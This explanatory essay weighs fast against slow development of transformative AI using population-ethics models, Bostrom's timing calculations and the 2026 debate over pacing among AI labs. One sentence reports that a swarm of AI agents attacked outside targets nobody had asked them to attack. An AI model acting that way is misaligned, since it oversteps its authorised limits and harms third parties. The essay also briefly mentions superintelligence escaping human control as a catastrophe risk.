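# Fast or slow development of transformative AI, judged by the welfare of everyone who may ever live

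## Two paths to transformative AI and the people each would affect

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. How fast to develop it is an ethical question as well as a technical and political one, because the pace affects who benefits and who bears the danger. Rapid development could give the people who live with it longer, healthier and richer lives, but it could also raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of future welfare. Most of that loss would fall on people who do not exist yet and, after a catastrophe, never would.

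The comparison is between two courses. The fast path brings the benefits of transformative AI sooner, at higher risk; the slow path brings them later, at lower risk. (This makes the slow path safer by definition. Whether any actual slowdown would make the world safer is a separate and disputed matter.)

Suppose everyone who ever lives on the fast path has a better life than anyone who ever lives on the slow path. The fast path can still be worse overall if catastrophe is likely to end it early, because it will then probably contain far fewer lives. This conclusion assumes that it is a loss when good lives never happen.

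### The dispute over pace in 2026

In 2026, people who run the leading AI companies began to argue publicly for slower development. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, a more cautious request than some headlines suggested (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

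The signatories went to a government because, they wrote in the text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Development under that pressure is racing, in which competition between firms or states sets the pace and nobody chooses it for everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone hold back. If that description is right, companies' current speed is poor evidence that anyone, on reflection, thinks it the best speed.

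Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought "an extra year or two" of work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. The essay also contains a case for speed. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

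Opponents of a slowdown cited rivalry with China and the interests of the sick. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes President Trump, who called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who feared that hasty regulation would lose the race with China. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, asked why medicine should wait because of speculation about what might happen. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026) warned of late diagnoses and of tools that never reach patients. Much of that column concerns specialised products, such as software that flags a nodule on a scan, which a limit on the most powerful general models need not affect. The medical argument matters to the choice between the two paths only to the extent that cures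 depend on frontier models. The column gives one such case, the use of general-purpose models in the search for antibiotics.

By the end of November the companies were proposing rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a stop neither feasible nor desirable, but outlined a law that would require testing and limit the use of new models to build their successors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may surpass people. The company added that its own pause in September had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

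Amodei had suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this far too little. He holds that only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small. The group's model, which Lifland calls highly uncertain, implies that Amodei's wait would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delays in dispute therefore range from weeks to many years. Models in ethics and economics often cover generations or centuries, because the risk may keep building long after the first decision about pace.

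### Whose welfare

In the claim that transformative AI will make people better off, "people" can mean at least three groups, and advocates of faster development often switch between them.

*People alive now* are the same people whichever path the world takes. This group includes the patients in Newton's and Townhall's arguments. It also includes everyone whose interests the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is limited to existing people and leaves all possible future generations for later work.

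*People who would exist on a given path* are all those who ever live if the world takes that path, from today until the end of human history. Each path has its own group of such people, and one group may be far larger than the other. Descriptions of a world without disease or poverty are mostly about these people. They can be accurate about how well each person would live without indicating how many people there would be.

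*Everyone who could ever exist* covers the people on both lists, including those who would live on the slow path but would never be born if the fast path led to catastrophe.

An advocate of speed might begin with a patient who will die without a new drug, move on to the splendid lives of that patient's descendants, and conclude that haste is best for humanity. The patient is alive now, but the descendants will exist only if the fast path lasts long enough to produce them, and the conclusion is about everyone who could exist, most of whom the advocate has not mentioned. Advocates of caution can make the opposite mistake. A catastrophe that kills people alive now would harm them terribly, but the absence of a thousand later generations would not harm them further, so if that absence matters, it matters for some other reason.

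### How risk builds up

"The risk" of AI can mean either the hazard or the cumulative risk. The hazard is the chance that catastrophe strikes in a given period, if it has not struck before. The cumulative risk is the chance that it strikes by a given date, and it builds up from the hazards of all the periods until then.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a hazard of 1% a month produces a cumulative risk of about 11% over a year. The chance of surviving each month is 0.99, so the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89. The cumulative risk is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard matters only if the world has survived the months before. Gan takes the 1% figure from the AI Futures Project, which offers it as an example of a legal cap on the existential risk that each company may cause. Even a single company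 operating at that cap for ten years would create a cumulative risk of about 70%.

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. An AI system, for example, could cause harm on any day it is in use. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, however long the world then stays there. Gan, who calls transition risk "step hazard", compares the two to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed. Climbing more slowly adds days at altitude but covers the same stretches. In Gan's model, slowing down by itself therefore adds state risk and does not change transition risk. The case for slowing down depends on how people use the extra time, above all on whether research makes the later steps less dangerous.

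### Rules for adding up welfare

To rank the two paths, someone has to combine the welfare of many people into one verdict. An aggregation principle is a rule for doing that, and four of them matter here:

- On the total view, the better outcome has the larger sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives.
- On the average view, the better outcome has the higher welfare per person who ever lives.
- The critical-level view is the total view with one change: each life counts only for its welfare above a fixed level.
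- On the person-affecting view, what matters is how people fare who exist already or will exist anyway, and there is no reason to create happy people for their own sake.

### The constant-risk model

A deliberately simple model expresses the problem in arithmetic. Its numbers are invented to show the problem's structure and are not estimates.

Every generation has the same number of people on both paths. On the fast path, every life has welfare 2 and the chance of catastrophe is always 20% per generation. On the slow path, every life has welfare 1 and the chance is always 2%. Catastrophe happens only between generations, so it prevents lives but cuts none short. A life at welfare 0 would be neither good nor bad for the person living it, and this fixed zero makes it meaningful to say that a life on the fast path has twice the welfare of one on the slow path.

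Write h for the hazard. The first generation is certain to live, the next lives with probability 1 − h, the one after that with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The expected number of generations, N, is the sum of these probabilities:

N = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

Everything after the leading 1 is the same series again, multiplied by 1 − h. So N = 1 + (1 − h)N, and solving for N gives N = 1/h. A hazard of 20% means 5 expected generations; a hazard of 2% means 50. (The model is a close relative of one by the philosopher Toby Ord, which David Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward*; Thorstad's sum starts only after the first period of risk, so he gets four centuries from a 20% hazard where the count here gives five generations.)

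If each life has welfare w, the expected total welfare is w/h, where one unit is one generation at welfare 1. This total is 2/0.20 = 10 on the fast path and 1/0.02 = 50 on the slow path. The fast path's expected total is a fifth of the slow path's, even though each life on it has twice the welfare.

The gap takes a while to open, as the generation-by-generation figures show.

| Generation | Chance that it lives, fast | Chance that it lives, slow | Expected total so far, fast | Expected total so far, slow |
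|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 17% | 85% | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 13% | 83% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 37% | 10.0 | 31.8 |
| No end date | | | 10 | 50 |

The fast path has the higher expected total welfare through the ninth generation, which is more than two centuries at about 25 years per generation. A planner who counted only those generations would choose the fast path, and the arithmetic would be correct. The slow path's entire advantage comes from people who live after that.

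The general rule follows from comparing the two fractions. The fast path has the larger expected total when its w/h exceeds that of the slow path, and rearranging gives:

welfare on the fast path / welfare on the slow path > hazard on the fast path / hazard on the slow path

The fast path comes out ahead only if it multiplies welfare per life by more than it multiplies the hazard. Here it doubles welfare but makes the hazard 10 times higher, so the slow path has the larger total. To change that result, the fast path would need welfare above 10 per life at the same hazards, or a hazard below 4% at the same welfare levels. Only the ratios matter. If both hazards were ten times lower, the totals would be 100 and 500, and the slow path would still be ahead by the same factor. Someone who thinks 20% is far too pessimistic therefore has no reason yet to prefer the fast path, unless they also think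 speed multiplies the hazard by less than it multiplies welfare.

The model makes the fast path look better than it should in two ways. Catastrophes in the model kill nobody, although a real one might kill everyone alive, and people on the slow path never catch up, although that path is supposed to bring the same benefits later. The model also makes the fast path look worse by treating all the danger as state risk that never fades, so people on that path face a 20% hazard in the fortieth generation just as in the first, whatever they have learned in between. If most of the danger lay in a single transition, the future after it could be long on either path, and dividing by a permanent hazard would be the wrong calculation.

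Even within the model, though, the fast path is better on some measures and the slow path on others. People alive now, if they are the first generation, get 2 on the fast path and 1 on the slow path, and the catastrophe never reaches them. Welfare per life is the same for everyone born later, 2 on the fast path and 1 on the slow path. But the expected number of generations is 5 on the fast path and 50 on the slow path, so the expected total welfare is 10 on the fast path and 50 on the slow path. Which of these comparisons should decide depends on whose welfare counts and on whether it is a loss when a good life never begins.

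## The case for speed from the interests of people alive now

In the constant-risk model, people alive now do better on the fast path partly because the model assumes that no catastrophe can affect them. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone at once, but he still finds, for a wide range of risk levels, that people alive today can expect longer and better lives if the launch comes soon.

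Bostrom's reason is that people will also die without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and without a radical change in medicine everyone now alive will die within decades. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because anyone can safely decline to play Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of death each day, and the risk adds up. Surgery may kill the patient at once, but success brings many more years in better health. When to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, how quickly surgeons are improving and how long the patient can hold out.

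The comparison assumes that superintelligence would be very good medicine. Bostrom expects it to speed up research so much that doctors could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and in his models death rates drop at the moment of launch. (He accepts that there may be no single such moment, but thinks the reasoning carries over to a gradual process.)

His restriction to existing people is narrower than the person-affecting view, which also covers a child who will be born next year whether AI development is fast or slow. He warns in the online version of the paper that the postponed analysis of future generations "might never get done". He did consider future generations in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

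### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, here about 1,400 years.

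Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

The general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

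x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The limit would rise to 98.6% if life after launch were twice as good, and to 99.7% if it were ten times as good. The length of life matters more. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the limit would be 33% if the quality of life stayed the same and 67% if it doubled.

The formula uses average life expectancy, so it ignores how the extra years are distributed. If only one person in ten (an invented proportion) received the treatment and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The limit would still be about 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking death for no extra years. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but treats the question as outside the paper's scope.

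The formula also gives failure a value of zero, the same as death. A forum post about the paper, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, lists outcomes worse than extinction as one of the paper's two biggest omissions. If failure were as bad for people as 1,400 years of life would be good, the limit would drop from 97% to just under 49%. But Bostrom notes that superintelligence that escapes human control might leave many people alive, so the tolerable chance of losing control could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

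### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never, there is the option of launching later, when the danger is smaller. In Bostrom's timing model, the launch risk falls by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances. If the fraction is a tenth, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Meanwhile, people continue to die at the existing rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year.

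Write P(t) for the launch risk after t years. The expected remaining years of life for someone alive today are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years of life that follow.

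A rule of thumb comes from asking what one more year of waiting does. About 2.5% of people die in that year, and each of them loses whatever chance a launch had of succeeding. Everyone else gains from the fall in launch risk. The prize is 1,400 years on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, and waiting pays while

yearly fall in launch risk > 2.5% × chance that a launch would succeed.

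(The exact condition subtracts m₁, or 0.07 percentage points, from the right-hand side, because people also get to live through the year of waiting.)

If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, waiting roughly breaks even. With an 80% chance of a successful launch, the risk has to fall by about 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting, and it falls by 2 points in the first year. The exact formula gives an optimal delay of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, it has to fall by only 1.25 points and falls by 5, so waiting is clearly better. If it starts at 5%, it has to fall by 2.4 points and falls by only half a point, so people alive now do best with an immediate launch.

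Setting the two sides of the exact condition equal gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress in continuous form, −ln(1 − g) for a yearly fraction g. From a starting risk p₀ above P*, the best wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀/P*) years. If the risk falls by half each year, P* is about 3%. If it falls by a tenth, P* is about 19%, and if it falls by only 1%, about 69%. The slower the safety research, the greater the danger at which this model favours a launch, because people would die of other causes before the danger shrank.

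These are some of the delays that Bostrom reports:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait in the table comes with a moderate rate of progress. Very fast research lowers the risk quickly, so a long wait is unnecessary, while very slow research lowers it too little each year to justify waiting. Most of the delays are a few years at most, but even the lower risks in the table are not small by ordinary standards. Someone who believes the risk is 50% and falling by a tenth a year should wait nearly a decade, even for purely selfish reasons.

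### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which works like an addition to the death rate. Expected life without superintelligence falls from 40 years to 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 discounted years, and expected life after a successful launch falls from 1,400 years to about 33. A successful launch then offers less than twice the expected life people already have, down from 35 times, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

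If a year after launch is twice as good as a year before, the limit rises back to about 72%. In the timing model, this effect is bounded because people must survive the launch to enjoy the better life. With a 3% discount rate and a launch risk that falls by a tenth a year, any risk above about 34% is worth reducing first, however good life after launch might be. When life after launch is better, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. At a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 11.3 years if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 6.7 years if quality doubles.

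Finally, extra years may matter less to people who already expect many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics. On this curve, doubling someone's discounted, quality-weighted years multiplies the value of those years by about 1.67, which makes such gambles less attractive.

The table shows all four versions, assuming that launch risk falls by a tenth each year. The waiting times are from Bostrom, and the now-or-never limits follow from his formulas.

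| Assumptions | Now-or-never limit | Wait at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The 97% figure is fragile because it depends on giving full weight to years many centuries away. The recommended waits change less at this rate of safety progress, but at slower rates they change a great deal. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the four versions recommend, in order, launching at once, waiting 29 years, launching at once, and waiting 4.4 years. Using the model therefore requires knowing how fast safety research reduces the risk, but Bostrom's rates are assumptions chosen to span the possibilities.

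### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research is unlikely to proceed at an even rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

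In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, then 5% and eventually 2%. The five years of preparation remove about 23% of the original risk, and the first 16 months after the system arrives remove about 48% of what is left. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years, the full period of faster progress, if it is 50%.

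If the decision-maker can also bring the system forward, the recommendation for both of those starting risks is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom condenses into "swift to harbor, slow to berth". From a starting risk of 50%, the system launches at a risk of about 26% under the accelerated plan and about 20% under the plan that keeps the five years. The extra six points are worth accepting for people alive now because roughly an eighth of them would otherwise die during the five years.

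The windfall also brings tests, and the best plan is then to decide when to launch based on their results rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk is unknown, anywhere from 1% to 99%, and that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail each test. In one scenario, where preparation lowers the risk by 10% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. In other scenarios, good results allow an earlier launch.

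The advice to move quickly is easier to follow than the advice to pause, because competition already pushes developers to be fast. The leading developer can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and Bostrom puts present leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. A longer pause would need an agreement between competitors or government action, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, a national security exemption might move the work into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. For such reasons, he denies that the models by themselves support any particular policy.

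Progress in ordinary medicine could also justify a longer wait. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a launch, since most of them would live to see it. Critics noted that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he builds detailed schedules for safety research. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timetable, but that it had been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause late. The critics are right that the estimate is missing, since a patient deciding about surgery would ask how likely a safer treatment was, and the main tables assume that none will arrive.

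### The old, the sick and the young

People alive now have conflicting interests in the launch date, because those with fewer years left cannot wait as long for safer technology. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under the basic formula, someone with ten expected years left does best with a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty does best with a launch in nearly 13 years. People whose lives are bad now, through poverty or misery, also do better with an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

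Many people think policy should give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay. The old and the sick count among the worse off if having few years left is a misfortune, and they're the people who can't wait for better odds. The poor also favour speed, because on average they have fewer years left than the rich. According to Bostrom, the younger populations of poor countries narrow this gap but don't close it.

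The conclusion depends on extra years being good for people at any age. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. A successful launch then loses much of its value, because most of the 1,400 years come after seventy, though a better quality of life still counts. The young have the strongest claim, since they haven't yet had their seventy years and an early launch could cost them those years. The old have little at stake either way. The full cup view therefore favours a significantly longer delay.

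Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that very long lives seem unappealing because people associate old age with pain, isolation and decline, which successful rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left. But the patients were choosing between months, so it offers little evidence about the value of the ninth century of a life, and the large numbers in the model come from centuries that late.

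The conflict also makes it matter who decides. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy, so the people in charge have a personal reason to hurry. A footnote describes the opposite danger. If power always lies with people who are neither very old nor very sick, each new group of leaders may have a personal interest in waiting a few more decades, and the launch may never come.

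### Objections to the moral starting point

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted debate about AI risk, and answered critics there. One critic cited a footnote where Bostrom allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97% risk that everyone dies has the same value in the simple model as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, so the critic concluded that nobody should accept the 97% risk either.

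Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and the later models add other considerations. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. He added that some people object to the very unequal lives the lottery would produce.

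The later models give a lower risk, but the same comparison applies to whatever risk remains. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, and the matching plan kills 32% of people. The distinction between killing and allowing people to die may be sound, but it comes from outside the models, which count only years of life, and it gives limited support to launching, since a launch would also be somebody's deliberate act.

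The critic added that the gamble is worse than the massacre for anyone who cares even slightly about the future. The massacre would leave 3% of humanity, some 250 million people, who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble could leave nobody. The two plans are equal for people alive now, so anyone who prefers the massacre for this reason is already giving weight to people who do not exist yet.

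Others on the forum applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. Under the now-or-never rule, any past generation with 40 years left to live should have accepted a 96% chance of human extinction in return for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. If a generation had been offered that gamble and taken it, people alive today would almost certainly not exist. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can answer that people who never exist have lost nothing. This is close to the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how a choice can wrong people who owe their existence to it. The answer is consistent, but the defender must then accept that if history had stopped in 1300, nothing would have been lost beyond the lives of those who took the gamble.

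Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He regards it as a possible component of a more complex view, or as one bloc in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory has influence according to its plausibility. This is a reasonable approach, but it means the models can only show what the person-affecting view recommends. The strength of the case for speed also depends on how much weight that view deserves.

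Another objection is that the models misdescribe people alive now, who care about more than their own lives. Parents want their children to flourish, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for family in the paper and expects its effects roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. The desire for humanity to continue is not offset in this way, and he said on the forum that it belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

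It remains unclear how strong that concern is. Some participants pointed to falling birth rates as a sign that people care much less about distant descendants than about living relatives. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts to later generations. His opponents answered that governments do plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends.

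Even modest concern for later generations delays the launch considerably. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all later generations. In the basic model, with a risk of 50% that falls by a tenth a year, purely self-interested people launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19%. People willing to make that sacrifice can wait almost 20 years, when the risk is about 6%. Near the date that is best for people alive now, a few more years of delay reduce each person's life expectancy only slightly, while the risk to later generations keeps falling.

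The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that living people would accept the gamble. He guesses that most would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people who reject the trade may not have considered that they will die anyway. But he thinks it would be extremely paternalistic to act against people's stated wishes on the basis of a calculation of their welfare. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A reader on the forum had made a similar complaint about the surgery analogy. Bostrom answered that the patient does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can inform it. For AI, he expected that processes well short of full legitimacy would settle the matter,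 whatever philosophers concluded.

Häggström also considers the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will conclude that haste is wise, and that Bostrom can then defend himself by saying he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Bostrom conceded on the forum that people might well quote the paper that way. Häggström feared in particular that it would encourage Amodei to press ahead, though by September Amodei was calling for a slower pace. The complaint concerns the paper's likely influence and does not dispute its arithmetic. It has some basis in the text, where Bostrom presents surgery as the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without repeating that the analogy suits only the interests of people already alive.

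The earlier paper *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. They should accept more because they may die while waiting, a risk of 2.5% a year on Bostrom's figures. Humanity survives these deaths because new people are born, so a year's delay threatens its survival only if something else might destroy it in the meantime.

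## The case for caution from the total welfare of everyone who could live

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out everyone who does not exist yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) included them and firmly favoured safety, though it began with what looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. An advanced civilisation could settle the roughly ten trillion stars in the supercluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. The total view counts those lives as long as they are worth living, so it seems that nothing could matter more than settling those stars sooner.

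Bostrom rejected the argument for haste because rushing could also prevent humanity from ever settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If the future lasts T years at a steady level of welfare, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of its total welfare. Cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total in expectation. The loss and the gain are equal when D = T/100, which is ten million years if T is a billion.

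How much delay is worth accepting to lower the risk by one percentage point therefore depends on how long the future could be. If humanity could expect only a million years, about the lifespan of a typical species, a one-point reduction would be worth ten thousand years of delay. If it could expect only a thousand years, the same reduction would still be worth ten years. In that case, Amodei's "extra year or two" of safety work would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a fifth of a percentage point.

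Bostrom wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when safety and speed conflict, but that someone concerned only with existing people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. His 2026 models examine that tradeoff. The total utilitarian argument for safety also assumes that welfare counts fully, or nearly so, whenever it occurs, so it fails if future welfare is steeply discounted.

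### Whether progress also brings the end forward

Bostrom's calculation is based on the assumption that delay reduces the value of the future. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that whether it does depends on how human history ends. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left.

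Suppose the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun. People then skip a year at today's level and gain a year at the final level, which may be far higher. But the end might also come a year sooner, for example because some later invention destroys humanity soon after its discovery. People then skip a year at today's level and get nothing in return. For a small advance, the change in total value is roughly:

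- with a fixed end date: (final value per year − present value per year) × years advanced
- with an end that moves with progress: − present value per year × years advanced

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the second case to an album that gets better as it goes on. A listener who skips a good early track reaches the best music sooner but hears one fewer song.

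Neither formula includes the length of the future. A year's head start is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of welfare per year. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of everything still to come, so its value grows the longer the future lasts. This is why Bostrom's exchange rate so heavily favors reducing risk.

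Ord does not claim that advancing progress is bad. The timing of an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption does not depend on progress, but faster progress could bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner. Ord does not try to settle which kind of catastrophe is more likely to end humanity. He also allows that faster progress might avoid some of the risk of staying at the present level, which would count in its favour. His calculation assumes that everything advances together, whereas AI development could speed up without matching advances in laws and institutions.

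### The launch model

In the launch model, the single decision is when to launch transformative AI, and the only danger is that the launch fails. The model's numbers are invented, like those of the constant-risk model. Each generation has welfare 1 before the launch and 5 after a successful one. If the launch fails, the living generation has welfare 0 and no generation follows. The risk of failure is 30% if the launch happens now and 10% if it happens one generation later.

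Take the first N generations, starting with the present one. If the launch happens now, each of them gets 5 with probability 0.7:

Launch now: 0.7 × 5 × N = 3.5N

If the launch waits, the first generation is certain to get 1, and each of the others gets 5 with probability 0.9:

Launch later: 1 + 0.9 × 5 × (N − 1) = 4.5N − 3.5

| Generations counted | Expected total, launch now | Expected total, launch later |
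|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 35.0 | 41.5 |
| 100 | 350.0 | 446.5 |

The first generation loses 2.5 from waiting and each later generation gains 1, so the slow path has the higher total from the fourth generation on, about a century from now. In the constant-risk model, it didn't have the higher total until the tenth generation.

For the general rule, let p be the risk of launching now and q the lower risk of launching a generation later. Let a be welfare before launch and b welfare after a success. Waiting has the larger total if

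a + (1 − q) × b × (N − 1) > (1 − p) × b × N.

Solving for N shows that waiting wins once the number of generations exceeds

N* = (1 − q − a/b) / (p − q).

With the original numbers, N* is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.2 = 3.5. Making life after launch even better hardly changes this, because it increases both the benefit of reaching that future sooner and the harm of losing it, and the two effects nearly cancel. However large b becomes, a/b can only shrink towards zero, so N* can't rise above 4.5.

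The gap between the two risks matters far more. If launching now carried a risk of 11% instead of 30%, N* would be 70 generations. At 10.1%, only a tenth of a percentage point above the risk after waiting, it would be 700 generations, or about 17,500 years. Someone who thinks waiting 25 years would reduce the risk that little can accept the total view and still want to launch now, unless they expect humanity to last more than about 17,500 years.

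Few proposals involve waiting a whole generation, though, and a shorter wait reduces N* proportionally. If a two-year delay lowered the risk from 11% to 10%, the slow path would be ahead after 140 years.

These figures assume a fixed end date, which favours speed. If N generations follow a successful launch whenever it happens, the totals are 3.5N for launching now and 4.5N + 1 for launching later, so waiting gives the higher total for every N. This would be true even if the two risks were equal, because waiting adds a generation at welfare 1.

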